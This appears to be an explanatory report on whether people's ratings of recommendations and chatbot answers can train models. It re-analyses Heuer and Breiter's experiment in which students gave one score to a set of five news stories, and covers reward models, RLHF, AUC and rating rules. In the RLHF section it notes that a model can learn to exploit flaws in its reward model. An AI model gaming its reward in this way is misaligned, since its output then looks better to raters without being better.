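# Can users judge the quality of machine-learning recommendations, and when can their ratings train a model?

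## What a rating of machine output is and what it is used for

Machine-learning systems pick many of the news stories, videos and products that people see online, and chatbots write answers to their questions. The companies behind these systems ask people how good the output is and use many of the replies to train later versions. A rating is any such recorded judgement, such as a number of stars, a thumb up or down, a score on a scale, or a choice between two answers. A model can learn about a fault from a rating only if the fault changed the rating.

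A set-level score is one rating for a whole list or a whole answer. For example, a news app might show a reader five stories and, beneath them, a single scale from 0 ("you can't be too careful") to 10 ("can be trusted"), on which the reader gives a 7. A scale under each story would have produced five item-level labels instead. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *How Fake News Affect Trust in the Output of a Machine Learning System*, used the five-story arrangement in an experiment because rating individual items would take users a lot of time and effort. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the 7 which story lowered the score, or whether any single story did.

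The five stories are a recommendation, which means that a program selected them from a larger stock because it predicted that you would want them. One common method, collaborative filtering, looks for similarities between users or between items (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*). If people with the same reading history as you liked a story about a port strike, that story may be among your five. A chatbot's answer is not a recommendation in this sense, but rating it raises the same problem, because a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down covers the many statements in the answer.

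### Who rates, and what counts as feedback

A rater is anyone whose judgement of the output is recorded. Readers of the news app are raters, and so are paid crowd workers and the doctors or lawyers who check answers in their own field. Professionals do much of the rating for the most popular chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models with human judgements, describes contracts that run for weeks and long instruction documents for the raters. Ordinary users contribute by clicking thumbs up or down, or by occasionally choosing between two answers. Language models now do some of the judging too. Lambert writes that academic researchers have found preferences from models about as useful as human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

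Feedback is explicit when a person deliberately assesses the output, knowing that the system will use the assessment. It is implicit when the system infers a preference from what the person does for other reasons. A reader who gives the five stories a 7 is giving explicit feedback, while one who opens the third story, finishes it and forwards it to a friend is giving implicit feedback. Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018) make the same distinction in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* and add that people may not know they are giving implicit feedback. Clicks, viewing time and purchases are all implicit feedback, and edits can be too. One tool in their review learns how to clean and combine data from the corrections that people make to a table.

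Explicit ratings are clear but scarce, because most users don't take the extra step of giving them. They are also biased towards more expressive users, as Li and colleagues note. Implicit signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a click may be an accident and a purchase may be a gift. A story that nobody opened may never have been shown to anyone. The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback is also blurred in Li and colleagues' interviews with 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Many of these users deliberately skipped posts quickly or clicked on them to influence what they would see next, which Li and colleagues call intentional implicit feedback.

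In the news app, a click has one advantage over the rating of 7, which is that it applies to a single story. But when a reader opens a fabricated story because the headline is outrageous, that click looks the same in the log as approval.

### From a rating to a trained model

The simplest use of a rating is as a label in supervised learning, which adjusts a model until its predictions come close to the right answers for many examples. Here, the right answer is the reader's score. If the model predicts a 5 for the list and the reader gives it a 7, training shifts the model's parameters so that its next prediction for a similar list is closer to 7. Other recommenders predict actions such as clicks rather than scores. *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models* (2026) concentrates on these, and starts from a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and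 a 1 wherever the user has bought or rated the item. A one-star review and a five-star review both appear in this table as a 1.

A rating can also serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output without being given a right answer, receives a number for it, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored high. The reader's 7 could be that number, but training requires scores for far more outputs than people have time to rate. Engineers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, on a limited number of human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. The reward model can then score as many outputs as the training needs.

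Most of the judgements that go into a reward model are comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, set out the usual arithmetic, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

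P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal rewards, the chance that a rater prefers one to the other is 50%. A gap of 1 makes the higher-reward answer's chance 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Engineers fit the reward model by searching for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable, which is supervised learning again, with preferences as the labels. If raters compare a clean answer with one that has a hidden error, and pick the clean one exactly half the time, the gap that best fits these comparisons alone is zero. The reward model will then give the two answers equal rewards, and nothing in the later training will discourage the error.

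Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce output that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly. Most versions penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, because it can otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the reward model without producing better output. RLHF was behind the success of ChatGPT. Lambert now counts it as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics.

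Active learning is training in which the model selects which examples a person should label next, so that limited human effort goes to the most useful ones. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) explains that the original form of RLHF did this in part, by sending raters the comparisons on which several reward models' predictions differed most.

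Human-in-the-loop training is the broader practice of repeatedly updating a model with people's corrections or ratings. For example, a news app might retrain every night on its readers' scores. If the app also picks some of the next day's lists to learn what readers think of them, it is doing active learning as well.

### Reliability, validity and sensitivity

"Accurate feedback" can mean at least three things, and ratings can have one without the others.

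Ratings are reliable if the scores agree when another reader scores the same five stories, or when the same reader scores them again a week later. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, find that teams rely heavily on agreement between raters and rarely check whether raters agree with their own earlier answers. They cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics, reported checking this.

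High agreement can also mislead. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether 568 comments by human peer reviewers were correct, and they agreed 84.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none, 1 is perfect), was only 0.12. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 83% of the time, as happens when one verdict is much more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.81 for the same judgements, so the low kappa doesn't show that the experts were guessing. Still, the 84.7% is weak evidence that they would agree on the rarer verdict, which is the one that matters when machine output already works fairly well.

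A rating is valid if it tracks the quality that the developer wants. Harvey and colleagues stress that reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because raters can share a flawed assumption or misread the instructions in the same way. If the developer wants truthful stories and every reader scores them by how lively they are, the scores will agree but measure liveliness instead of truthfulness.

A rating is sensitive, as the term is used here, if it changes when one part of the output goes wrong. Health researchers use a similar property called responsiveness, which *Implementation outcome instruments for use in physical healthcare settings* defines as the ability to detect change. Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues (2016), in *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)*, describe an international consensus that sorts the properties of patient questionnaires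 into reliability, validity and responsiveness. Sensitivity could count as part of validity, since a score that ignores a fabricated story does not correctly measure a list that contains one. This report treats it separately because a developer can easily check validity only on clear cases, which won't expose this fault.

Some invented scores show how that happens. Three readers each rate three lists, and reader A rates them again a week later.

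| List | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Reader A, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five good stories | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Five bad stories | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Four good stories, one bad | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

On the all-good and all-bad lists, the readers' ratings are within a point of one another, reader A repeats the earlier scores exactly, and good lists get high scores while bad lists get low ones. A developer who tested only those lists would have good reason to start training, but would miss that the list with one bad story has the same average as the list with none, 7.67.

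### Hits, misses, false alarms and AUC

When raters judge items one at a time, four measures describe how well they do it. Suppose a reader scores ten stories from 0 to 10, six of them genuine and four fabricated:

| Stories | Scores |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 9, 8, 7, 6, 4, 3 |
| Fabricated | 5, 3, 2, 1 |

Here, a score of 4 or less counts as a flag. A fabricated story that the reader flags is a hit. The reader flagged three of the four, so the hit rate is 75%. The fabricated story that scored 5 is a miss, so the miss rate is 25%. The reader also flagged two of the six genuine stories, which gives a false alarm rate of 33%. In medical statistics, the hit rate is called "sensitivity", which differs from the sensitivity of a set-level score. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reverses the terms, so that a hit is a true headline that someone accepts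 as true.

A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate. A more suspicious reader who gave every story two points less, stopping at 0, would catch all four fabricated stories but also flag three of the six genuine ones. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants correctly identified 79.2% of false news items but only 47.2% of true ones, a false alarm rate of 52.8%. The test had only two false items and four true ones, so these figures are rough, but much of the participants' apparent skill at spotting false news came from a tendency to distrust news in general.

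AUC measures how well a reader tells genuine stories from fabricated ones, regardless of whether the reader tends to score high or low. It stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots hit rate against false alarm rate as the threshold for a flag moves along the scale. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen genuine story has a higher score than a randomly chosen fabricated one, with ties counting half. The ten stories form 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The genuine story scores higher in 21 of them and ties in one, so AUC is 21.5/24, or about 0.90. It is also 0.90 for the suspicious reader, because taking two points off every score leaves the order unchanged. A value of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means none. AUC also equals the U statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, a standard test for comparing two groups of scores, divided by the number of pairs. *Rejecting conspiracies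 doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* gives two further reasons for using AUC: it draws on the full range of the rating scale, and it assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Bad News is an online game meant to teach people to spot misinformation. Early evaluators considered it successful because players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. Seabrooke and colleagues report on a re-analysis using AUC, which here measures how well players' ratings separate true headlines from fake ones. In all but two cases, it found that players became more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true from fake. One of the two exceptions was a study in India that used different headlines before and after the game. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants, varied which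 headlines came first, and found no improvement in AUC.

AUC can also be calculated from set-level scores, here for two tasks in the table of three readers. The first is to tell good output from bad when each list or text is uniform, meaning its parts are all of about the same quality. Every score for the all-good list is higher than every score for the all-bad list, so AUC is 1. The second is to notice the bad part in mixed output, which is mostly good but contains one or a few bad items or statements. When the readers' first scores for the all-good list are compared with those for the list with one bad story, the nine pairs split evenly, so AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

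## An experiment in rating five news stories with one score

Heuer and Breiter put real readers in the position of the three invented readers. In May 2017, 82 students at a German vocational school rated sets of five news stories, giving each set a single score. Sets of fairly trusted stories scored clearly higher than sets of distrusted ones, but one distrusted story among four trusted ones made little difference to the score. The second finding would matter a great deal to anyone training a model on such scores, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

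The students came from six classes, all training in IT but without formal lessons in machine learning. Their average age was 21.4, and 73 of the 82 identified as male. Heuer and Breiter wanted a uniform group so that differences in schooling and background would not obscure the results. To make the students wary before the experiment, they demonstrated how a program learns to read handwritten digits and why it inevitably gets some wrong. They also explained fake news with examples such as the story that Pope Francis had backed Donald Trump.

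### Phase 1: one story at a time

The stories came from two days of public Facebook posts by 13 sources. Seven were quality media (such as public broadcasters and newspapers of record), three were tabloids and three were fake news blogs. Each student rated 20 stories: eight from quality media, four from tabloids and eight from the blogs. The posts looked as they do on Facebook, with a headline, an opening paragraph, a picture, the source's name and logo, and the number of likes, comments and shares. Students could not open the full article. They rated each story on the same 0-to-10 trust scale as in the news-app example, which Heuer and Breiter adapted from a European Social Survey question about trust in other people.

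Most of the students' ratings were low. About 53% were between 0 and 3, 28% were between 4 and 6, and only 18% were 7 or higher. Median ratings by source ranged from 1.0 for one of the blogs to 6.0 for three of the quality outlets. Six of the seven quality sources took the top six places, although the sixth tied with a tabloid at 4.5. The seventh, a public television outlet, came eighth with 4.0, but the experiment included only one of its articles, which received 25 ratings, while every other source received more than 100.

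As an outside check, nine media researchers ranked the 13 sources by trustworthiness. All nine put the public television outlet in their top four, which suggests that the students' low score for it was due to the particular article they rated. Otherwise, both groups generally ranked quality media above the rest. One researcher was an exception, ranking a fake news blog fifth and a quality outlet tenth. Neither group consistently separated the blogs from the tabloids.

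This is fair evidence that the students' ratings were valid in a broad sense, although the researchers ranked the names of outlets and never judged the stories. *Trust in news on social media* (Heuer and Breiter, 2018), an earlier study of 108 German high-school students, found the same correspondence between pupils' ratings of news items and experts' rankings of sources. *Helping People Deal With Disinformation* (Heuer, 2021) later noted that a few users in that study trusted news far too much or far too little.

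### Phase 2: one score for five stories

In the second phase, a program showed students sets of five stories that they had not yet seen, in random order. It chose the stories by their median rating in phase 1, counting a median of 0 to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 10 as high. The sets were not personalised, although the students believed that a machine-learning system had picked the stories for them personally. Heuer and Breiter wanted to compare scores across students, and they had too few participants to train a real recommender. Students were not asked to look for a fake story. They scrolled through the five posts at full size and then gave the whole collection one score from 0 to 10.

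Four types of set reached more than ten students each:

| Set | Stories, by phase 1 median | Number of scores | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-medium | Five medium | 19 | 5.0 |
| One-low | Four medium, one low | 36 | 4.5 |
| Low-and-high | Three medium, one low, one high | 55 | 3.0 |
| All-low | Five low | Not stated | 3.0 |

Heuer and Breiter compared each pair of set types with the Mann–Whitney test. The test gives a p value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the type of set had no effect on the scores. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below .05.

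| Comparison | U | Reported p |
|---|---|---|
| All-medium and all-low | 258.5 | .0008 |
| All-medium and one-low | 303.5 | .2491 |
| All-medium and low-and-high | 358.5 | .0204 |
| One-low and all-low | 619.5 | .0024 |
| One-low and low-and-high | 801.5 | .0618 |
| Low-and-high and all-low | 1141.5 | .0250 |

The main result, in the first two rows, is that scores for the all-medium set differ significantly from those for the all-low set but not from those for the one-low set. The one-low set also scored significantly higher than the all-low set. On these figures, students rated a set with one distrusted story much like a set with none.

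Scores for the all-medium and all-low sets differed clearly but still overlapped a lot. Many students gave an all-low set 6 or more, and many gave an all-medium set less than 5. A developer with only one student's score would often guess wrongly which of the two sets the student had seen.

### Good company or a hard task

Heuer and Breiter suggest that an untrustworthy story may benefit from appearing among trustworthy ones, and they call their result a possible "first indication" of this. The result surprised them because students had given untrustworthy stories low ratings in phase 1, and the briefing had warned them about fake news. Earlier research by Dzindolet and colleagues had also found that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust even reliable aids. In this experiment, one untrustworthy story among five had no such drastic effect.

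The simplest alternative explanation, which Heuer and Breiter raise, is that the task was too hard. A student who has to read five posts and reduce them to one number may not pick out the weak one. Heuer and Breiter doubt this because the students distinguished the low-and-high set from both the all-medium and the all-low sets, which suggests that they could cope with mixtures. Another possibility is that students noticed the bad story and took off about half a point, which is roughly what averaging five stories would produce.

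A developer would respond differently to each of these. If good stories make a bad one seem more credible, readers might still trust it when asked about it separately, as long as the other stories stay on the screen. If the task is too hard, shorter lists or a separate rating for each story should help. If students averaged, they had no trouble judging the bad story, and more scores would reveal it. One score per set cannot show which of these happened, because a student who overlooked the bad story and one who noticed it but didn't mind could both have given a 5.

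Heuer and Breiter advise developers to evaluate how well users can give feedback before training active learning or human-in-the-loop systems on it. This is sensible whichever explanation is right, because without that test developers can't know whether the scores contain the information that training needs.

### Recalculating the results

The figures in this part are new calculations from the U values and group sizes published in Heuer and Breiter's paper.

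The all-medium set received 19 scores and the one-low set received 36, which makes 19 × 36 = 684 pairs. The Mann–Whitney test produces two U values that add up to the number of pairs. Heuer and Breiter report the smaller, 303.5, so the larger is 380.5 and the AUC is 380.5/684, or about 0.56. That is slightly better than chance, in the direction we would expect if some students gave the set a lower score because of the bad story.

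At least three of the reported p values appear to be one-sided. If the type of set made no difference, U would average 342, half of 684, with a standard deviation of about 56. The observed 303.5 is roughly 0.68 standard deviations below that average. The chance of a result at least that far below is about .25, which matches the reported .2491. The usual test, for a difference in either direction, would give twice that, about .50. The reported values for the other two comparisons with known group sizes also match only the one-sided calculation. A one-sided test is legitimate when researchers commit to a direction beforehand, but Heuer and Breiter mention no such commitment and describe their question as whether the ratings differ.

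Heuer and Breiter do not state how many scores the all-low set received. A count of about 53 would reproduce all three of the set's p values if they are again one-sided, so the set's AUCs in the next table are based on that count.

Six tests also give chance six opportunities to produce a significant result. The Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each p value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the reported values and then applying the correction gives:

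| Comparison (higher-scoring set first) | AUC | Two-sided p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-medium and all-low | 0.74 | .002 | .010 |
| One-low and all-low | 0.68 | .005 | .029 |
| All-medium and low-and-high | 0.66 | .041 | .24 |
| Low-and-high and all-low | 0.61 | .050 | .30 |
| One-low and low-and-high | 0.60 | .12 | .74 |
| All-medium and one-low | 0.56 | .50 | 1 |

The low-and-high and all-low sets have the same median, so the order in that row is an assumption.

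Four of the six differences were significant as reported, but only two remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The all-low set scored lower than both the all-medium set and the one-low set. Holm's method, a less strict correction, gives the same result. This weakens Heuer and Breiter's reply to the suggestion that the task was too hard, because their reply depends on students telling the low-and-high set apart from the all-medium and all-low sets, and neither of those differences remains significant.

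There are also more scores than students. The three groups with known sizes add up to 110 scores, and an all-low group of 53 would bring the total to 163, or about two for each of the 82 students. Heuer and Breiter describe the groups as independent, but some students must have contributed more than one score. A student who is suspicious of everything would then lower several scores at once, while the Mann–Whitney test assumes that the scores are independent. All the p values here, including the recalculated ones, are therefore approximate.

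The comparison that did not reach significance may have missed a real difference because its groups were small. If the true AUC were 0.56, an experiment with groups of 19 and 36 would have a statistical power of only about 10%, meaning a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 830 people, half rating all-medium sets and half rating one-low sets.

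The true AUC may differ from 0.56. With groups of 19 and 36, it would have to be about 0.73 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is almost the same as the 0.74 between the all-medium and all-low sets, so one bad story would have had to lower the scores nearly as much as five bad stories did. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.39 to 0.72, so the raters may have noticed the bad story a good deal or not at all.

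Heuer and Breiter's claim that participants "are not able to distinguish" the two sets is stronger than their data support. A null result from a sample this small shows only that any difference was too small for this experiment to find.

### Trusted stories that were only middling

A larger sample would not have solved every problem, because the sets were a weak test. Heuer and Breiter wanted to place one low-rated story among four high-rated ones, but the students gave too few high ratings in phase 1 for this. The "trustworthy" set in the main comparison was therefore the all-medium one, whose median score was 5.0, the midpoint of the scale. A 5 may mean that a student found the stories moderately trustworthy or had no opinion. It was the most common score for the all-medium set and a strong peak for the one-low set, as one would expect if many students were undecided about both.

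The bad story also may not have been much worse than the other four. A phase 1 median of 3 counted as low and a median of 4 as medium, so some one-low sets could have differed from an all-medium set by one point on one story. One fabricated report among four stories from a newspaper of record would have made a much sharper contrast.

Heuer and Breiter had no independent record of which stories were true, so they based these labels on other students' median ratings. A fabricated story that convinced most students would have counted as medium. This probably happened, since one of the three fake news blogs had a median of 4.0, higher than two of the tabloids. Some all-medium sets may therefore have contained a fake story too, and a true story from a disliked tabloid could have been the "low" story in a one-low set. So the experiment tested whether one distrusted story lowers a set's score, rather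 than whether one false story does. Sets built this way could not single out the false stories that readers believe, which are the errors that most need catching.

The low-and-high set had the strangest result. It differs from the one-low set only in having a high story in place of a medium one, which should raise its score, yet its median was 3.0, compared with 4.5 for the one-low set. Five low stories also had a median of 3.0. If students averaged the stories, the low-and-high set should have scored about as well as the all-medium one. If they judged a set by its worst story, the one-low set should have scored just as badly. If they overlooked single bad stories, neither set should have scored much lower than the all-medium one. Perhaps a very trustworthy story makes a bad one more noticeable, but that explanation was devised after seeing the results. Chance is at least as plausible, since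 the difference between the one-low and low-and-high sets has a two-sided p of .12. But if chance can move a median by 1.5 points in groups of 36 and 55, the half-point difference between the all-medium and one-low sets is also weak evidence of a real effect.

The setting also limits the result, because the students saw no posts from their own friends, chose none of the sources and could not open an article to check it. Heuer and Breiter argue that if people with a technical background and a warning about fake news cannot do the task, laypeople are unlikely to manage it. But it isn't obvious that training in IT helps anyone judge a news story.

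### Later work

No direct replication of the five-story experiment seems to have appeared by the end of 2026. Heuer's later descriptions differ in how strongly they state the result. In 2021, Heuer still wrote that it "could be the first indication" that bad stories benefit from appearing alongside good ones. The abstract of Heuer's doctoral thesis, *Users & Machine Learning-based Curation Systems* (2020), goes further and presents the limits of users' ability to provide input data as demonstrated. A German summary of the thesis, in *Warum YouTubes KI gefährlich ist und was wir dagegen tun können* (Heuer, 2022), likewise describes important limits on users' ability to supply good training data about fake news. For set-level scores, this experiment cannot support claims that strong.

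Later in the thesis, Heuer tested explanations of why a system recommends particular items and found that they did not help even journalists. Heuer recommends audits instead, in which programs pose as users and record what a platform recommends. Audits do not depend on ordinary users noticing a bad item and marking it down.

In *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, Orchinik (2024) tested the effect of surrounding stories more directly by randomly assigning people to news feeds that were largely true or largely false. Participants were more likely to believe a false headline after seeing many true ones, and to disbelieve a true headline after seeing many false ones. They also made errors faster on the rarer type of headline, which suggests they were relying on a quick expectation formed from what they had already seen. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape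 Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports the same pattern in a preregistered experiment and a replication with incentives.

These findings make it more plausible that people judge a false story more favourably when it appears among true ones. They also show the effect in judgements of single headlines, so it cannot be caused only by scoring a whole set at once. But they do not easily explain Heuer and Breiter's result. In phase 1, the students had just read 20 stories, eight of them from fake news blogs, and had given low ratings to more than half. If expectations carry over into new settings, as Orchinik found, the students should have started phase 2 expecting bad stories, and they would have had little time to adjust over four middling posts.

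*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* gives some indirect support to the suggestion that the task was too hard. Participants saw one headline at a time, either true or altered to contain misinformation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was to be accurate. True headlines averaged 3.61 and false ones 2.63. A time limit narrowed the estimated gap between true and false headlines by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. Readers who skim five posts before giving one score may also become less discerning, although Heuer and Breiter's experiment had no time limit.

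Two further studies show that an overall rating can reflect the mix of good and bad items. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, varied the share of false headlines that people saw in two experiments with 2,735 participants in total. Trust in the news fell as the share rose. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a recommender predicted whether each of 30 listeners would like the next song, and was right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Every ten songs, the listeners rated their trust in it from 1 to 9. Trust was higher at each higher level of accuracy, starting with the first rating.

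Listeners knew their own taste and could recognise each wrong prediction as soon as the song played, an advantage that news readers lack. This suggests that the obstacle in the news experiment was the difficulty of spotting a bad story rather than the single score. But Cheung and colleagues did not compare flawless output with output that has a single fault. The differences in accuracy between their music systems were large, and even the best system was wrong one time in five.

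## What one score for a whole set can reveal

How much one bad story lowers a set's score depends on how the rater combines five impressions into one number. Heuer and Breiter did not determine how their students did this, but the published figures are detailed enough to test some possibilities.

### Three rating rules

Suppose a set has k items. Good items deserve a score of g, bad ones deserve b, and D is the difference between them. A rater who gives every item equal weight follows the mean rule:

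score = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ) / k + noise

Here q₁ to qₖ are the qualities of the items, and the noise covers mood, guesswork and personal habits in using the scale. Swapping one good item for a bad one lowers the expected score by D/k. If good stories deserve an 8 and bad ones a 3, D is 5, so one swap in a set of five good stories lowers the expected score from 8 to 7.

Under the worst-item rule, the rater scores the whole set by its weakest part:

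score = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₖ) + noise

One bad story now lowers the set's score from 8 to 3, no matter how many good stories the set contains, and a second bad story doesn't lower it further.

Under the weighted rule, the rater takes an average in which a bad item counts w times as much as a good one. With one bad item among k, the weights add up to w + k − 1, so the score falls by wD/(w + k − 1). Setting w to 1 gives the mean rule, and a very large w gives nearly the worst-item rule. If w is 3, one bad story in five lowers the score from 8 to about 5.9.

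Under all three rules, an all-good set and an all-bad set differ by D. A smaller difference takes more ratings to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two groups of equal size, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² ratings, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Dividing δ by k therefore multiplies the number of ratings needed by k².

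| Rule | Share of D lost, one bad item in 5 | Share of D lost, one bad item in 20 | Ratings needed, compared with all-good against all-bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 5% | 25 times (5 items), 400 times (20 items) |
| Weighted, w = 3 | 43% | 14% | 5 times (5 items), 54 times (20 items) |
| Worst item | 100% | 100% | The same number |

A chatbot's answer can easily contain 20 statements. If people rate such answers by the mean rule, a test that needs 20 ratings per group to tell entirely good answers from entirely bad ones would need 8,000 per group to detect one bad statement among the 20.

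### The news scores under each rule

The all-medium and all-low news sets differed with an AUC of about 0.74, which relies on the estimated count of 53 scores for the all-low set. To apply the rules, we can convert this AUC into a standardised gap, d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

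AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The unrounded AUC of 0.743 corresponds to a d of 0.92. Under the mean rule, one low story in five produces a fifth of that, or 0.185, which converts back to an AUC of 0.55. The observed figure was 0.56.

The students' scores for the one-low set are almost exactly what averaging would produce. Detecting a gap of 0.92 takes about 18 ratings per group, while detecting a gap of 0.185 takes about 460, far more than the experiment had.

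The same method gives predictions for the other comparisons, assuming that a medium story is as far below a high one as it is above a low one.

| Comparison (AUC above 0.5 means the first set scores higher) | Mean rule | Weighted rule, w = 3 | Worst-item rule | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-medium and one-low | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| One-low and all-low | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
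| All-medium and low-and-high | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Low-and-high and all-low | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| One-low and low-and-high | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In the first two rows, the mean rule fits well and the worst-item rule fits badly. With so few scores, these rows are also compatible with the weighted rule, and with students having overlooked the low story altogether, which would give 0.50 and 0.74.

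None of the three rules explains why the low-and-high set scored so poorly. If this was more than chance, the students must have followed a rule in which replacing a story with a better one can lower the set's score, as it could for a rater who dislikes uneven sets.

### How film fans rate five films at once

Sharma, Harper and Karypis (2019), in *Learning from Sets of Items in Recommender Systems*, directly tested rating rules, including one that penalises unevenness. They asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to rate sets of five films on a scale from half a star to five stars. They drew each set at random from films the user had already rated, so they had each rater's own opinion of every film, while Heuer and Breiter had to rely on other students' medians. After Sharma and colleagues removed users who had rated sets implausibly fast, 854 users and 29,516 sets remained.

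Most set ratings were within half a star of the user's average rating for the five films. Larger differences were more common in sets that mixed films the user liked and disliked, and in more of these cases the set rating was below the average than above it. Some users consistently rated sets lower than their average for the films, and others consistently rated them higher.

To model these habits, Sharma and colleagues compared the mean rule with two alternatives. One assumes that a user averages only the worst few films or only the best few, with the number depending on the user. The other adds a personal adjustment for unevenness:

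score = mean + β × standard deviation of the five film ratings

A negative β means that the user marks uneven sets down. On the more uneven sets, the typical error (root-mean-square) was 0.597 stars for the mean rule, 0.509 for the worst-or-best-few rule and 0.521 for the unevenness rule. Some of the improvement is automatic, because Sharma and colleagues chose each user's settings using the same ratings they used to measure the fit. The worst-or-best-few rule also could not do worse than the mean, because averaging all five films was one of its options.

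In this comparison, 268 users tended to mark uneven sets down, giving more weight to the bad items, while 224 tended to mark them up, giving more weight to the good ones. These habits partly cancel when many users' ratings are averaged, so the mean rule is a reasonable first guess for that average, even though it describes some individuals poorly.

One bad film was hard to detect from a single score for the set, even though these raters already had an opinion of every film. Replacing a film that a user rates 4 with one they rate 1 lowers the mean by 0.6 stars, about as much as the mean rule's typical error. A single score for a set of news stories dilutes the effect of a bad story in the same way, and readers also have to notice that the story is bad.

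The unevenness rule doesn't adequately explain the low-and-high news set's score. If medium stories deserve a 5, low ones a 3 and high ones a 7, a β of about −1.6 would bring that set down to its observed median of 3.0, but it would also lower the one-low set to 3.3, below its observed median of 4.5. A β of −1.6 would be extreme, too, since only 135 MovieLens users had a β beyond 0.5 in either direction, while 374 did not.

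### Working out which item was bad

A learner that receives only set-level scores has to work out which items raised or lowered them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The learner can solve it with scores for overlapping sets, but not with a single score for five stories.

Take three stories, A, B and C, which readers see in pairs and rate by the mean rule. The pair A and B scores 8, A and C scores 5, and B and C scores 5. Doubling each score gives the pair's total:

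A + B = 16, A + C = 10, B + C = 10

The only solution is A = 8, B = 8 and C = 2, so C is the bad story, even though nobody rated it separately. With more stories and noisy scores, regression finds the story qualities that come closest to reproducing all the set scores.

Estimates derived from set scores are noisier than direct ratings. Each estimate in this example combines three scores, so its random error is about 1.7 times that of one direct rating. If readers see six stories in six sets of five, each set leaving out a different story, the error grows to 4.6 times, and matching the precision of direct ratings takes 21 times as many scores. Sets of five drawn at random from a large pool of stories take only about five times as many, because any two stories rarely appear together. Each score still requires reading five stories, so readers must read about 25 times as many stories as they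 would with direct ratings.

Regression also fails in ways that more ratings can't fix. If two stories always appear together, the scores show only their combined quality, and recommenders often show similar items to the same people. Regression can also fail by assuming the wrong rule. Suppose A is good, B and C are bad, and readers follow the worst-item rule. Every pair then scores 2, and a regression based on the mean rule gives A a 2 as well. If instead A and B are both good and readers don't notice that C is fabricated, all three pairs score 8 and C is rated as highly as the others. Further ratings from such readers would only increase the learner's confidence in the mistake.

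Sharma and colleagues tried to infer users' ratings of individual films from their ratings of whole sets alone. Their best model had a typical error of 0.971 stars, compared with 0.976 for a baseline that gave every film the user's average set rating. The model's prediction was closer than the baseline's for only 50.4% of film ratings, so it had learned almost nothing about particular films from the set ratings.

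Learning each user's taste from about 35 set ratings per user was harder than finding a false news story. A false story is false for everyone, so scores from different readers can be combined to identify it. In simulated data with many more sets, Sharma and colleagues' models recovered much of the pattern. In the real data, adding some ratings of individual films improved the predictions. With enough of these ratings, a standard model trained on them alone beat the models that also used set ratings.

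### Known proportions and known failures

Machine-learning researchers have studied two less noisy versions of this problem. In one, called learning from label proportions, the learner knows what share of each set is bad but not which items are. For example, a fact-checker might report that one of five stories is false without saying which. Under the mean rule, a trust score is a noisy version of this kind of label. From the medians in the news experiment, we would estimate the bad share of the one-low set as (5.0 − 4.5)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 25%, when the true share was 20%.

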